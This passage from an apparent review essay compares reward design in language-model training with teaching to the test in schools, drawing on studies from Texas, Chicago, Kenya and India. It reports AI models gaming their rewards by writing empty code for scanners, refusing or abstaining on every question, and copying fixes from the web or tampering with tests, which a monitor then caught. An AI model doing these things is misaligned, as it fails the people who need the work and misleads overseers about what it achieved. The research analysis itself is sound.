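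Other parts of post-training could also lengthen code. Kadam calls length biases in reward models and GRPO plausible causes of verbose code, but notes that the research on those biases did not examine code quality. Test conditions also matter. An agent is likely to write worse code than it could if it gets no feedback, has no record of its earlier reasoning and is told only to solve the problem, as the effect of the prompts on GPT-5.5 suggests.

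GPT-5.5 had both the best test results and the least eroded code among the 15 models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on its predecessor mainly in quality. Test results and code quality can evidently improve together, which suggests that pressure to pass tests does not ruin code in proportion to its success. These results don't rule out that such pressure harms quality, however, because the developers may have rewarded quality separately, and they have not said enough about their training to tell whether they did.

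The programming half of Wen and colleagues' study comes closest to a before-and-after experiment on code. After training on easy tests, the model's wrong programs became more tangled. This is direct but limited evidence of worse structure after test-graded training. The researchers based it on reading wrong answers and did not systematically measure maintainability across all programs, and the length limit that Chandna and colleagues criticised may explain some of the change.

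Kirchner and colleagues found that grading only correctness made mathematical solutions hard to follow, which gives some reason to expect the same for code. But a programmer who writes obscure code may soon be unable to extend it, whereas nobody has to build on a finished solution to a school problem. If models train on long tasks in which later tests depend on earlier code, poor structure could lower their reward, so the tests could indirectly encourage some maintainability.

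Kadam trained two Gemma models with reinforcement learning, but his reward required programs to pass their tests and have no findings from automatic code checkers, so his experiment cannot isolate the effect of tests. The missing experiment is to train one copy of a model on that combined reward and another on tests alone, then have maintainers review code from several points in each run without knowing which copy wrote it. It would also need tasks that return to earlier code, because bad structure can do little harm in a single 17-line patch.

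## Adding the missing quality to the grade

If leaving a quality out of the grade causes neglect, adding it should undo some of the damage. Researchers can test this by training copies of one model on the same tasks and changing only the reward. In most of these experiments the added quality improved, while the score on the original grade sometimes barely fell and sometimes fell a lot. The models also often learned shortcuts to the new reward, such as refusing every question or writing no code, and the researchers had to change the grade again.

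### Credit for "I don't know"

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao restored abstention by making 10% of the training problems unanswerable, but that changed the questions as well as the reward. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the questions the same. They used GRPO to train two open models on 19,200 factual questions from the NaturalQuestions dataset. One copy of each model earned 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Another copy earned 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer.

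The table gives results on held-out questions, including results for KARL, the method Gao and colleagues propose. The last column is correct answers minus wrong answers, which is the score when each error deducts a point.

| Model | Reward in training | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| | Right or wrong | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 12.6 |
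| | Three-way | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
| | KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −21.5 |
| | Right or wrong | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% | −26.0 |
| | Three-way | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 6.8 |
| | KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 2.1 |

The right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention in both models, and the three-way reward increased it on the same questions. This is strong evidence that the grade itself suppresses "I don't know". The right-or-wrong reward affected errors less consistently. Qwen's wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 63.0%, but Llama's fell from 55.3% to 43.7% because it learned to answer more questions correctly. The three-way reward cut errors sharply in both models, but accuracy, the original grade, was 21 points lower for Llama and 25 points lower for Qwen than under the right-or-wrong reward.

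The size of the credit for abstaining matters too. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two smaller models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, adding "I don't know" as a fifth option. They gave 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and a credit for abstaining that they varied from −0.5 to 0.3. A model with probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average by answering, so abstaining scores higher whenever p is below (1 + credit)/2.

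| Credit for abstaining | Abstaining pays if the chance of being right is below | Granite-3.3-2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen-3-4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6% | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0% |
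| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0% |

A blind guess among four answers is right 25% of the time, so a credit of −0.5 never makes abstaining better than guessing, and neither model abstained at that setting. At 0.3, Qwen's error rate and its share of correct answers both fell 17 points from their levels before training, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that moderate credits reduce errors "without severe accuracy degradation". At −0.25 and 0, Qwen's error rate fell by at most 0.3 points. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

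Credit for abstaining can also have no effect. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time before training, so there were almost no abstentions to reward. After training with a credit of −0.25, it never abstained, although its accuracy rose from 46% to 66%. Jha and colleagues then tried teaching the model to abstain first, by fine-tuning it on examples with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version abstained on 39% of problems. Its errors fell from 54% to 26%, and its correct answers fell from 46% to 35%.

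### Models that stop answering

At a credit of 0.3, Granite abstained on every question. The models' scores before training explain why they behaved so differently. When it had to answer everything, Granite was right 46.8% of the time and wrong 53.2%, for an average score of −0.064, so abstaining scores more at a credit of either 0 or 0.3. Qwen averaged 0.35, which is more than the highest credit.

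The GRPO formula makes this problem worse. Suppose that 12 of a model's 16 attempts at a question are wrong and the other four are "I don't know". Under the three-way reward, the average is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each abstention gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as a correct answer gets when four of the 16 are correct. Lowering the reward for abstaining to −0.9 doesn't change the advantage, because the formula divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion to the gap between the two rewards.

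Gao and colleagues found that, early in training, the signal about when to abstain came mostly from groups of attempts with only errors and abstentions. They call the result an "abstention trap". In their run with the smallest batch, Llama soon abstained on everything, so every attempt earned the same reward and learning stopped.

KARL makes the reward for abstaining depend on whether the model can answer the question. An abstention earns −1 if any attempt in the group is correct and 1 if none is. To keep the model trying, the first stage of training uses the plain right-or-wrong reward on half of the questions. When that stage used the plain reward on all of them, the model had stopped abstaining by the end of it, so the second stage had no abstentions to reward and the abstention rate stayed at zero.

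KARL was 4.0 points more accurate than the untrained model for Llama and 3.3 points more accurate for Qwen, but 13.6 and 10.7 points less accurate than the copies trained with a right-or-wrong reward. Whether it beats the fixed three-way reward depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If each error loses one point, KARL does better on Llama and worse on Qwen. However, the Qwen model trained with the three-way reward answers only 17% of questions, which would make it nearly useless for many purposes.

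Developers usually expect the penalty for drifting from a reference model to prevent this kind of collapse. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows why it may not. If a model answers with probability p, the training signal that changes its willingness to answer is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.001 when p is 0.001. The penalty's pull towards the reference model contains the same factor, so both weaken as the model stops answering. The proof assumes that answering every question loses points on average, and that the model uses a shared internal signal to decide whether to answer, so training on hard questions also makes it less willing to answer easy ones.

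Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 500 questions that it answered correctly 94–97% of the time when it had to answer. In all three runs, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. In a control without the reward signal from the hard training questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter version collapsed just as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps, in a single run. These experiments show that collapse can happen but not how often, because the researchers built the training mix so that answering everything would lose points.

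They also found that GRPO can make the size of a developer's penalty for wrong answers irrelevant. Once answers become rare, a group of 16 attempts contains at most one answer, and its advantage is √15 if it is right or −√15 if it is wrong, whatever the size of the reward or penalty. A penalty of 9 then has the same effect as a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 4.5, a model should answer only if it is more than 82% likely to be right, but GRPO then trains it to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. This weakens the case for applying Kalai and colleagues' error penalties for tests directly to training.

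Che and colleagues' remedy is to have the model answer every question in training and report its confidence, c. The developer later makes the model abstain by withholding answers whose confidence is too low. The score for the report is 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Used alone, this score can reward a model for becoming less accurate. A model that is right 40% of the time and reports c = 0.4 earns 0.76 on average, but if its accuracy falls to 10% and it reports c = 0.1, it earns 0.91. Adding 2 points for each correct answer fixes this, because the averages become 1.56 and 1.11.

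With the combined reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model became confident enough to answer about 80% of the questions in the test, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A small component read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would express its confidence equally well in words.

### Rewarding true statements

Long answers contain many claims, some true and some false, so a single label of right or wrong fits them poorly. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compared three rewards on the same starting models. The first was a judging model's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. The second was the share of an answer's claims that retrieved web pages supported. The third, the paper's own binary factuality reward, was 1 if a checking model found no contradiction between the answer and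 the retrieved pages, and 0 otherwise.

| Reward (Qwen3-8B) | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Overall quality, from a judging model | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Share of claims supported | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary factuality | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

AlpacaEval uses a language model to estimate which answers people would prefer. Training with the general judge left the AlpacaEval score almost unchanged but raised the share of wrong claims in long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%. On the 4-billion-parameter version, it rose from 66.2% to 68.1%. These increases are small, and it is unclear how much the judge's own grade improved. One example suggests why such a judge might neglect accuracy. When the researchers corrected the only factual error in an answer, its score rose by just 0.1.

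Rewarding a model for the share of its claims that were supported reduced errors, but the model learned to write vague, trivially true statements or true statements that had little to do with the question. Its AlpacaEval score fell by 12.5 points.

The binary reward reduced errors more and lowered the AlpacaEval score by less than one point. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly dropped false statements. On short questions, it learned to abstain and gave slightly fewer correct answers. When it had to guess, its accuracy was about the same as before training.

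This reward does not favour useful answers over empty ones, however, because an empty answer cannot contradict anything. The drift penalty has to discourage empty answers instead. When Chen and colleagues weakened it, the model earned its reward with overly short answers and its AlpacaEval score dropped. They also stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%. This precaution is sensible, but it means those benchmarks are not fully independent evidence that the method has few side effects.

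### Code that passes a scanner as well as its tests

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, trained copies of the same model on tests alone, on automatic quality checks alone, and on a mix of the two, which they call REAL. This is much of the experiment that METR and Orlanski could not run because they studied finished models. The security check traced whether user input could reach a sensitive operation, such as a database query, without safeguards. The maintainability check used MyPy, a standard tool, to find missing or inconsistent type labels, which tell programmers what kind of data a function expects.

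The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of tasks.

| Task set | Measure | Before training | Tests only | Quality checks only | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries (85) | Passes tests | 64.7% | 87.1% | 63.5% | 85.9% |
| | Passes security check | 88.2% | 5.9% | 100% | 100% |
| | Passes both | 58.8% | 3.5% | 63.5% | 85.9% |
| Mixed security risks (164) | Passes tests | 29.9% | 78.0% | 34.1% | 75.6% |
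| | Passes security check | 39.0% | 34.8% | 83.5% | 82.9% |
| | Passes both | 11.0% | 28.7% | 28.7% | 61.6% |
| Programming puzzles (519) | Passes tests | 59.0% | 66.7% | 56.5% | 66.7% |
| | Passes type check | 15.8% | 15.0% | 94.4% | 92.3% |
| | Passes both | 10.8% | 12.1% | 54.1% | 62.0% |

Training on tests alone made the database code far less secure. The number of programs passing the security check fell from 75 of 85 to five, while the number passing their tests rose from 55 to 74. Security also fell slightly on the mixed tasks, and it fell on both sets of tasks for two smaller models. Type-check results hardly changed in the 7-billion-parameter model, so there the neglected quality lagged instead of declining.

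The combined reward restored security with very little loss in test performance. Compared with training on tests alone, the model passed the tests on one fewer database task, four fewer mixed tasks and the same number of puzzles. The loss was larger for a model with half a billion parameters, which passed 58.5% of the mixed tasks instead of 73.2%.

The security check is an independent measure for the copy trained only on tests, but it also served as the grader in REAL's training, so the scores near 100% may overstate the improvement. The check also tends to flag uncertain cases, so some of the flagged database programs may have been safe. Clean type labels are only a small part of what METR's maintainers looked for.

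In early experiments on another dataset, Yao and colleagues found that a model trained only to avoid flagged code learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments. Grading the code on both tests and quality checks removed the incentive to do this.

Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) met the same problem in *PurpCode* while training models to write secure Python and to refuse help with cyberattacks. Their models learned that a response with no code always counts as secure. The researchers changed the reward for these tasks to 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal without code and 0 for insecure code. Refusals kept some credit because some requests are malicious.

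This is the abstention problem again. Writing code earns more reward than refusing, on average, only if the code has more than an 80% chance of being secure, so a model that succeeds 70% of the time would do better to refuse. To discourage needless refusals, Liu and colleagues also trained on ordinary programming problems with tests and on basic security questions for which such refusals earned no reward.

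The 14-billion-parameter model improved on most measures. On one set of risky prompts, the share of secure responses rose from 39.6% to 98.4%, and the model answered 97.9% of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, up from 90.1%. Correctness changed only slightly, rising from 79.9% to 82.4% on one set of programming problems and falling from 68.5% to 66.4% on another. These gains include the effect of an earlier stage in which the model studied written security rules. On a benchmark that checks correctness and security together, the model scored 48% at the start, 52% after that stage and still 52% after reinforcement learning.

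A security score can be misleading by itself. SafeCoder, an older method that Liu and colleagues tested, scored 97.9% on the same risky prompts, almost equal to PurpCode. But it answered only 26.3% of the harmless requests and solved 48.8% of the programming problems, compared with 82.4% for PurpCode's model. Kadam found similar gaming elsewhere, including fixes that satisfied an automatic checker but not reviewers.

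### Graders that use the finished product

No scanner can judge whether a web page looks right or its menus work. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes graders for this kind of work. All of the results are the developer's own, and many come from internal models and benchmarks that outsiders cannot check.

The team first had a judging model grade each page against a rubric of about 26 items covering function, content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality. The judge read the source code and looked at screenshots. Its rankings of eight models on 671 tasks correlated with human rankings at 0.81 to 0.91, but it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual head-to-head comparisons. The lower figure matters more because training relies on the scores of individual answers, although ties may explain some of the disagreement.

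Models optimised against judges that only read code and looked at still images learned to write more and more code for styling and interaction, because longer code scored higher. A length penalty is the most direct answer, but it also penalises useful length. If a correct answer scores 1 and each token subtracts 0.001, an extra 200 tokens are worth writing only if they raise the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points. If the penalty is too low, some padding still raises the score, but if it is too high, it discourages necessary work.

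The Qwen team instead changed what the judge could observe. A model plans actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form, and a program carries them out in a real browser. The judge then scores the page using recordings of what happened and the source code. In training, this interactive judge led to higher test scores than the static ones, and the length of the code stayed stable. The team also had a model write four versions of each page and trained it on the one the interactive judge preferred. After this training, the model's score in the company's human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. Because this compares the model only with itself before the training, it doesn't show how much better the interactive judge is than a static one.

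The team found a similar problem in bug-fixing tasks graded by tests. Some models passed by looking up the original fix online or by tampering with the tests, which is reward hacking in the usual sense. The researchers added a monitor that reviewed each attempt's commands and penalised suspicious ones, and they updated its list of tricks during training. Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks solved without a flagged shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5%, while the share solved with a flagged shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%. The original grade, which counts both, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%. Because the same monitor was used to penalise shortcuts and to measure them, any trick missing from its list would be counted as a legitimate solution.

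From these cases the team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model becomes more capable, so developers have to keep improving the grader along with the model. In the bug-fixing runs without the monitor, the pass rate stayed high late in training while honest solutions declined sharply. This supports the conclusion for one grader, but the general claim goes further than the evidence. The paper also cites a theorem that no procedure can decide every interesting property of every possible program. The theorem is true but less relevant than it sounds, because a grader only has to judge the programs a model actually writes.

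### Grading the proof

Grading a proof requires following its argument, and Petrov and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the models they tried as graders gave far too much credit. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek trained a model to grade proofs. It gave 1 to complete and rigorous proofs, 0.5 to proofs with minor gaps and 0 to proofs with a fatal flaw, and they rewarded it for matching the scores of human experts.

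This reward did not depend on the verifier's reasons, so a verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the flaws the verifier reported were real, and added that judgment to the verifier's reward. They then trained a model to write proofs, rewarding it for high scores from the verifier and for accurately assessing its own proofs.

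The resulting model, given a large amount of computing per problem, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition. Earlier in 2025, the best model in Petrov's study had earned less than a third of the marks on the USA olympiad. The exams and the amount of computing differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of grading proofs. The contest results also don't show whether grading proofs reduced accuracy on problems with a single final answer.

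## Teaching to the test in schools

Much of the evidence on Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a teacher paid by test scores comes from the United States, Kenya and India, where officials and charities attached ratings, sanctions, prizes or bonuses to scores. Researchers then measured learning that those scores did not cover. In Texas, Chicago and Kenya, results on the test tied to incentives rose faster than other measures of learning. In an Indian trial, however, scores also improved in subjects that carried no bonus.

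### How scores outrun learning

A test samples a subject because no exam has time to cover all of it. *Teaching to the Test*, an article from the American educators' association ASCD, uses the example of a 25-question test on a list of 500 words. A pupil who knows 200 of the words should get about 10 right if the 25 are typical, and the score of 40% is then an accurate estimate of how much of the list the pupil knows. If the teacher then copies the test and drills those 25 words, the pupil scores 100% the next time, but has learned only 15 new words and now knows 43% of the list.

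Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, define score inflation as a rise in scores larger than the improvement in mastery warrants. They give each part of a subject two weights. The test weight is how much the score changes when a pupil gets better at that part, and the inference weight is how much the part matters to the conclusion people draw from the score. Suppose a maths course has four equally important topics and its test covers two of them equally. All four topics have an inference weight of 25%, but the two tested topics each have a test weight of 50% and the other two have a test weight of zero.

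If the teacher moves time to the tested topics, which Koretz and Béguin call reallocation, pupils might gain 20 points on each of those and lose 10 on each of the others. The test score then rises by 20 points, while mastery of the course rises by only 5. The score is accurate for the two tested topics but overstates the gain across the course. Koretz and Béguin accept that an accountability system can do a lot of good overall even if it distorts teaching.

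Coaching exploits details of the test that have little to do with the subject. A preparation book for the Massachusetts state exam pointed out that questions on Pythagoras' theorem generally have whole-number answers, and told pupils to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 and their multiples. A pupil who sees a right triangle with short sides of 6 and 8 can then write 10 without knowing the theorem, so the score is misleading even about the topic tested. Marking schemes also encourage coaching. One teacher told researchers, "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't."

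Both tactics depend on tests staying similar from year to year. Koretz (2005) explains in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* that matching the test more closely to the curriculum does not solve the problem. A well-matched test is still a sample, so teachers can aim at the parts that keep coming up.

To detect score inflation, researchers compare the trend on the high-stakes test with the trend on an audit test, which covers a similar subject but has few or no consequences for schools. American studies usually use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal exam given to a sample of pupils across the country. It covers a broad range of content, and schools rarely prepare pupils for it. But it covers only certain grades in certain years, and pupils may not try hard on a test that does not count. Low effort has less effect on comparisons of trends,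 as long as it stays about the same from year to year. Koretz and Béguin propose building the audit into the high-stakes test by adding questions on neglected topics and questions that ask about familiar topics in an unfamiliar form.

### Texas and Chicago

In the 1990s Texas used its state test, the TAAS, to rate schools and decide whether pupils could graduate, and the results could also affect teachers' and principals' evaluations. Scores rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with the state's gains on NAEP, a national test, using standard deviations, a common scale for tests with different marking systems. For comparison, the gap between white and black pupils on large American tests was usually 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations.

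Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-graders' reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on racial group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, and much of that gain also occurred nationwide. The gap between white and black pupils narrowed substantially on the state test but grew slightly on NAEP, and by 1998 it was about half as wide on the state test as on NAEP.

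Fourth-grade maths was an exception, as Texas pupils' NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, much more than scores rose nationally. Their gains on the state test were larger still. Texas pupils' wider skills therefore did not decline, but they improved far less than their state test scores did.

Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the pupils took the state test. The table shows how strongly results correlated, for individual pupils and for school averages. A correlation of 1 means two measures rank pupils or schools identically, and 0 means they are unrelated.

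| Measures compared | Pupils | School averages |
|---|---|---|
| Independent science test and hands-on science test | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Independent maths test and independent science test | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| State maths test and independent maths test | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| State maths test and state reading test | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Subsidised school lunches and independent maths test | −0.10 | −0.72 |
| Subsidised school lunches and state maths test | −0.08 | 0.13 |

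School averages usually correlate more strongly than individual results, because averaging removes some of the noise. That held for the independent tests, but a school's average on the state maths test was almost uncorrelated with its average on the other maths test. Poorer schools, where more pupils received subsidised lunches, scored lower on the independent tests but not on the state test. This could mean that some schools, perhaps especially the poorer ones, prepared pupils narrowly for the state exam. The state published its questions each year, and the next year's looked much the same.

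Klein and colleagues did not test that explanation, and they caution that the 20 schools were not representative of the state. Some pupils also got nearly every question on the state test right, which may have made the gaps between groups look smaller than they were. Because the whole state adopted the test, there were no Texas schools without it for comparison. A few months earlier, another team at RAND, the research institute where Klein worked, had praised Texas's progress on NAEP. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the apparent conflict. Klein and colleagues reply that the two teams studied different questions using different data.

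A similar gap opened nationally after the federal No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required annual testing. Eduwonkette (2008), a blogger for Education Week, reported that state scores had since risen significantly more than NAEP scores.

Chicago provides better causal evidence. From 1996 the city made low-scoring pupils repeat a year and put low-scoring schools on probation. In a 2005 paper, the economist Brian Jacob compared the results with the city's earlier trend and with other large Midwestern cities. Reading and maths scores on the high-stakes test rose sharply, but the policy did not raise younger pupils' scores on a low-stakes state exam. The pattern of answers suggested that the gains on the high-stakes test came mainly from skills specific to it and from greater effort.

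Jacob also found that teachers shifted their attention away from science and social studies, which carried low stakes. Schools placed more pupils in special education and held some back a year early. The Chicago case most closely matches the teacher example in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, because Jacob could observe teachers moving effort away from the low-stakes subjects.

### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

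*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports a trial in 100 poorly performing primary schools in western Kenya. For two years, a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers in 50 of the schools, chosen at random. The prizes, such as suits, tea sets and blankets, were worth between 21% and 43% of a month's salary. Schools won them for a high average score on the government's exams for grades 4 to 8, or for the largest improvement. To stop teachers from pushing out weak pupils, the charity counted every pupil enrolled at the start and gave very low marks to those who missed the exam.

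For the audit, the charity also gave free exams that had no connection to the prizes. The table shows the difference between the prize schools and the comparison schools in standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome | First year | Second year | Year after the prizes ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | +0.13 SD | +0.22 SD | +0.03 SD |
| Pupils sitting the government exams | +6.4 points | +7.0 points | −0.5 points |
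| Score on the government exams | +0.05 SD | +0.14 SD | +0.08 SD |
| Score on the unrewarded exams | +0.05 SD | −0.02 SD | – |
| Pupils dropping out | −0.8 points | −0.8 points | +0.2 points |
| Test preparation sessions | +4.2 points | +7.4 points | – |
| Teacher attendance | −1.4 points | +0.2 points | – |

Most of the second-year gain on the prize formula came from higher exam attendance. Averaged over the seven subjects, a pupil who missed the exams was counted as scoring about 13 out of 100, while the average pupil who sat them scored 38. Persuading an absent pupil to attend therefore added about 25 marks, or 2.06 standard deviations, even if the pupil had learned nothing more. Participation rose by 7 percentage points, which contributed 0.144 standard deviations (2.06 × 0.07), about two-thirds of the gain. Better exam results accounted for the rest.

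Some of that remainder came from exam technique. On the harder part of the charity's English exam, pupils in the prize schools improved more on multiple-choice questions, the usual format of the government exams, than on fill-in-the-blank questions. The comparison included only four multiple-choice questions, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it fits with the extra preparation sessions. Teachers in the prize schools were no more likely to come to school, assign homework or change how they taught. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework, but their pupils' reports showed no difference.

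The prize schools' advantage on the formula disappeared once the prizes stopped. By then many pupils had left the sample, and Glewwe and colleagues could not tell whether pupils had kept all or none of what they had learned for the government exams. They also found no statistically significant difference between the effects on the government exams and on the unrewarded exams.

Glewwe and colleagues found no harm to the broader measures either, which they might have expected if test preparation had displaced ordinary teaching. Kenyan schools ran the preparation sessions in the evenings, at weekends and during holidays, so teachers could add them without cutting lessons. Wider learning seems to have lagged behind the rewarded score, staying about where it was while the score rose.

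### Bonuses for teachers in India

A larger trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had a more hopeful result. It covered 500 schools and about 55,000 pupils, according to Marginal Revolution's blog post *Teacher Performance Pay* (2009). The researchers randomly assigned schools to individual bonuses, group bonuses, a cash grant, an extra teacher or no change. Teachers earned bonuses based on their pupils' average improvement on tests run by outsiders. *Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries*, an early report on the trial, gives the average bonus as 3% of annual pay.

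*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) found that after two years, pupils in schools where teachers could earn bonuses were ahead of those in comparison schools by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. It found no adverse consequences. The 2009 version reported gains on questions that tested understanding as well as on mechanical ones. The bonus schools also did better than the comparison schools in subjects without a bonus, and better than schools given extra resources of similar value.

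The unrewarded subjects are the more persuasive check, because teachers had no direct reason to prepare pupils for those tests. The advantage also continued for as long as the scheme ran. Pupils who spent all five years of primary school under individual bonuses scored 0.52 standard deviations higher in science and 0.30 higher in social studies.

Glewwe and colleagues point out that some of the Indian questions were multiple-choice, so exam technique could have helped pupils with unfamiliar questions and in other subjects. As in Kenya, the bonuses led to more preparation sessions and did not improve teachers' attendance. But exam technique would need to have a very large effect to explain, on its own, a gain of half a standard deviation in science. In 2010, Glewwe and colleagues expected the evidence to become clearer once the scheme ended.

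### Pass marks and school ratings

The Kenyan and Indian schemes rewarded average scores, so a one-mark gain counted the same for every pupil who sat the exams. Many American systems instead counted how many pupils passed. Suppose the pass mark is 60, four pupils score 25, 56, 58 and 85, and a teacher has time to raise one of them by 5 marks. The class average rises by the same amount whichever pupil the teacher chooses. The pass rate rises from 25% to 50% if the teacher helps the pupil on 56 or 58, but does not change if the teacher helps either of the others. A school that wants a higher pass rate therefore has little reason to spend time on pupils who will pass anyway or are unlikely to pass.

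Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied two accountability reforms in Chicago, the city's own in 1996 and No Child Left Behind in 2002. After both, reading and maths scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the weakest. The difficulty of passing varied between grades and years, and the gains suggested that teachers focused on pupils near the current pass mark. This is neglect of pupils rather than subjects, and an average can hide it, because large gains in the middle raise the average even if the weakest pupils gain nothing.

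The longest follow-up comes from Texas high schools in the 1990s, where pass rates helped to determine a school's rating. Deming, Cohodes and colleagues linked pupils' school records to their later education and earnings in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016). Schools at risk of being rated "Low Performing" raised scores on the high-stakes exams. Their pupils were later more likely to have attended college and completed a four-year degree, and they earned more at age 25. Teachers would find it hard to coach pupils for a degree or a salary, so these outcomes are a stricter check on the gains than a second exam would be.

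Pressure to achieve a higher rating had no overall effect, but it seriously harmed the lowest-scoring pupils, who completed less education and earned less. The same state system therefore helped pupils in some schools and harmed the weakest pupils in others. A school trying to avoid the bottom rating may have to help its weak pupils pass, whereas a school seeking a higher rating may find it easier to exclude them from its results. Cullen and Reback (2006) examined how Texas schools tried to raise their reported results by changing which pupils were exempt from testing.

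### Cheating and test security

Some teachers raise scores by cheating. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for Chicago classrooms where scores jumped unexpectedly and pupils' answers followed suspicious patterns. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that relatively small changes in incentives strongly affected how often they did so. Strict cut-offs seemed to increase cheating. Cheating manipulates the measure rather than neglecting unmeasured work, but it also produces scores that pupils will not match on an audit test. In Kenya, the charity disqualified one school in the first year because its teachers had colluded with exam monitors.

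Phelps (2017), in *The "Teaching to the Test" Family of Fallacies*, rejects the belief that high stakes cause score inflation. *Source of Lake Wobegon* makes the case against that belief in more detail. It attributes inflation to lax test security, whatever the stakes, and argues that the studies linking stakes to inflation left out other variables. This is a fair criticism of the Texas evidence. Teachers there gave the state test to their own pupils, whereas outsiders usually ran NAEP, so the two tests differed in security as well as stakes.

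It is less convincing for Kenya, where outside monitors supervised the government exams and an analysis of pupils' answers found little sign of cheating. Because the prize program was assigned at random, the extra preparation and higher exam attendance can be attributed to it. But the gains in exam scores were small and uncertain, so the trial is clearer evidence of narrow effort than of inflated scores.

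### Why the results differ

Narrow, predictable tests reward narrow teaching. Texas reused the same kinds of question each year, and Kenya's government exams were almost all multiple-choice. The Indian tests included questions designed to measure understanding, so practising a single format would have helped less. Test breadth cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Texas's fourth-graders improved well beyond the national trend on NAEP in maths but made only ordinary gains in reading under the same accountability system.

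The results also depend on whether rewarded and unrewarded subjects compete. Klein and colleagues note that the school day in Texas has a fixed length, so more test preparation often means less time for other subjects. Chicago's teachers similarly shifted away from science and social studies. In India, better reading and arithmetic may have helped primary pupils learn science, which would make the subjects complements in Holmstrom and Milgrom's sense. This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

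Teachers with spare capacity can do more of one thing without doing less of another. Kenyan teachers missed about 20% of school days, so they had plenty of room to teach more. The prizes did not improve their attendance, though, and the extra effort went into test preparation sessions. Spare capacity may explain why nothing got worse in Kenya, but the improvement was still narrow. Deming's schools at the bottom of the ratings may also have had more room to improve than those trying to earn a higher rating.

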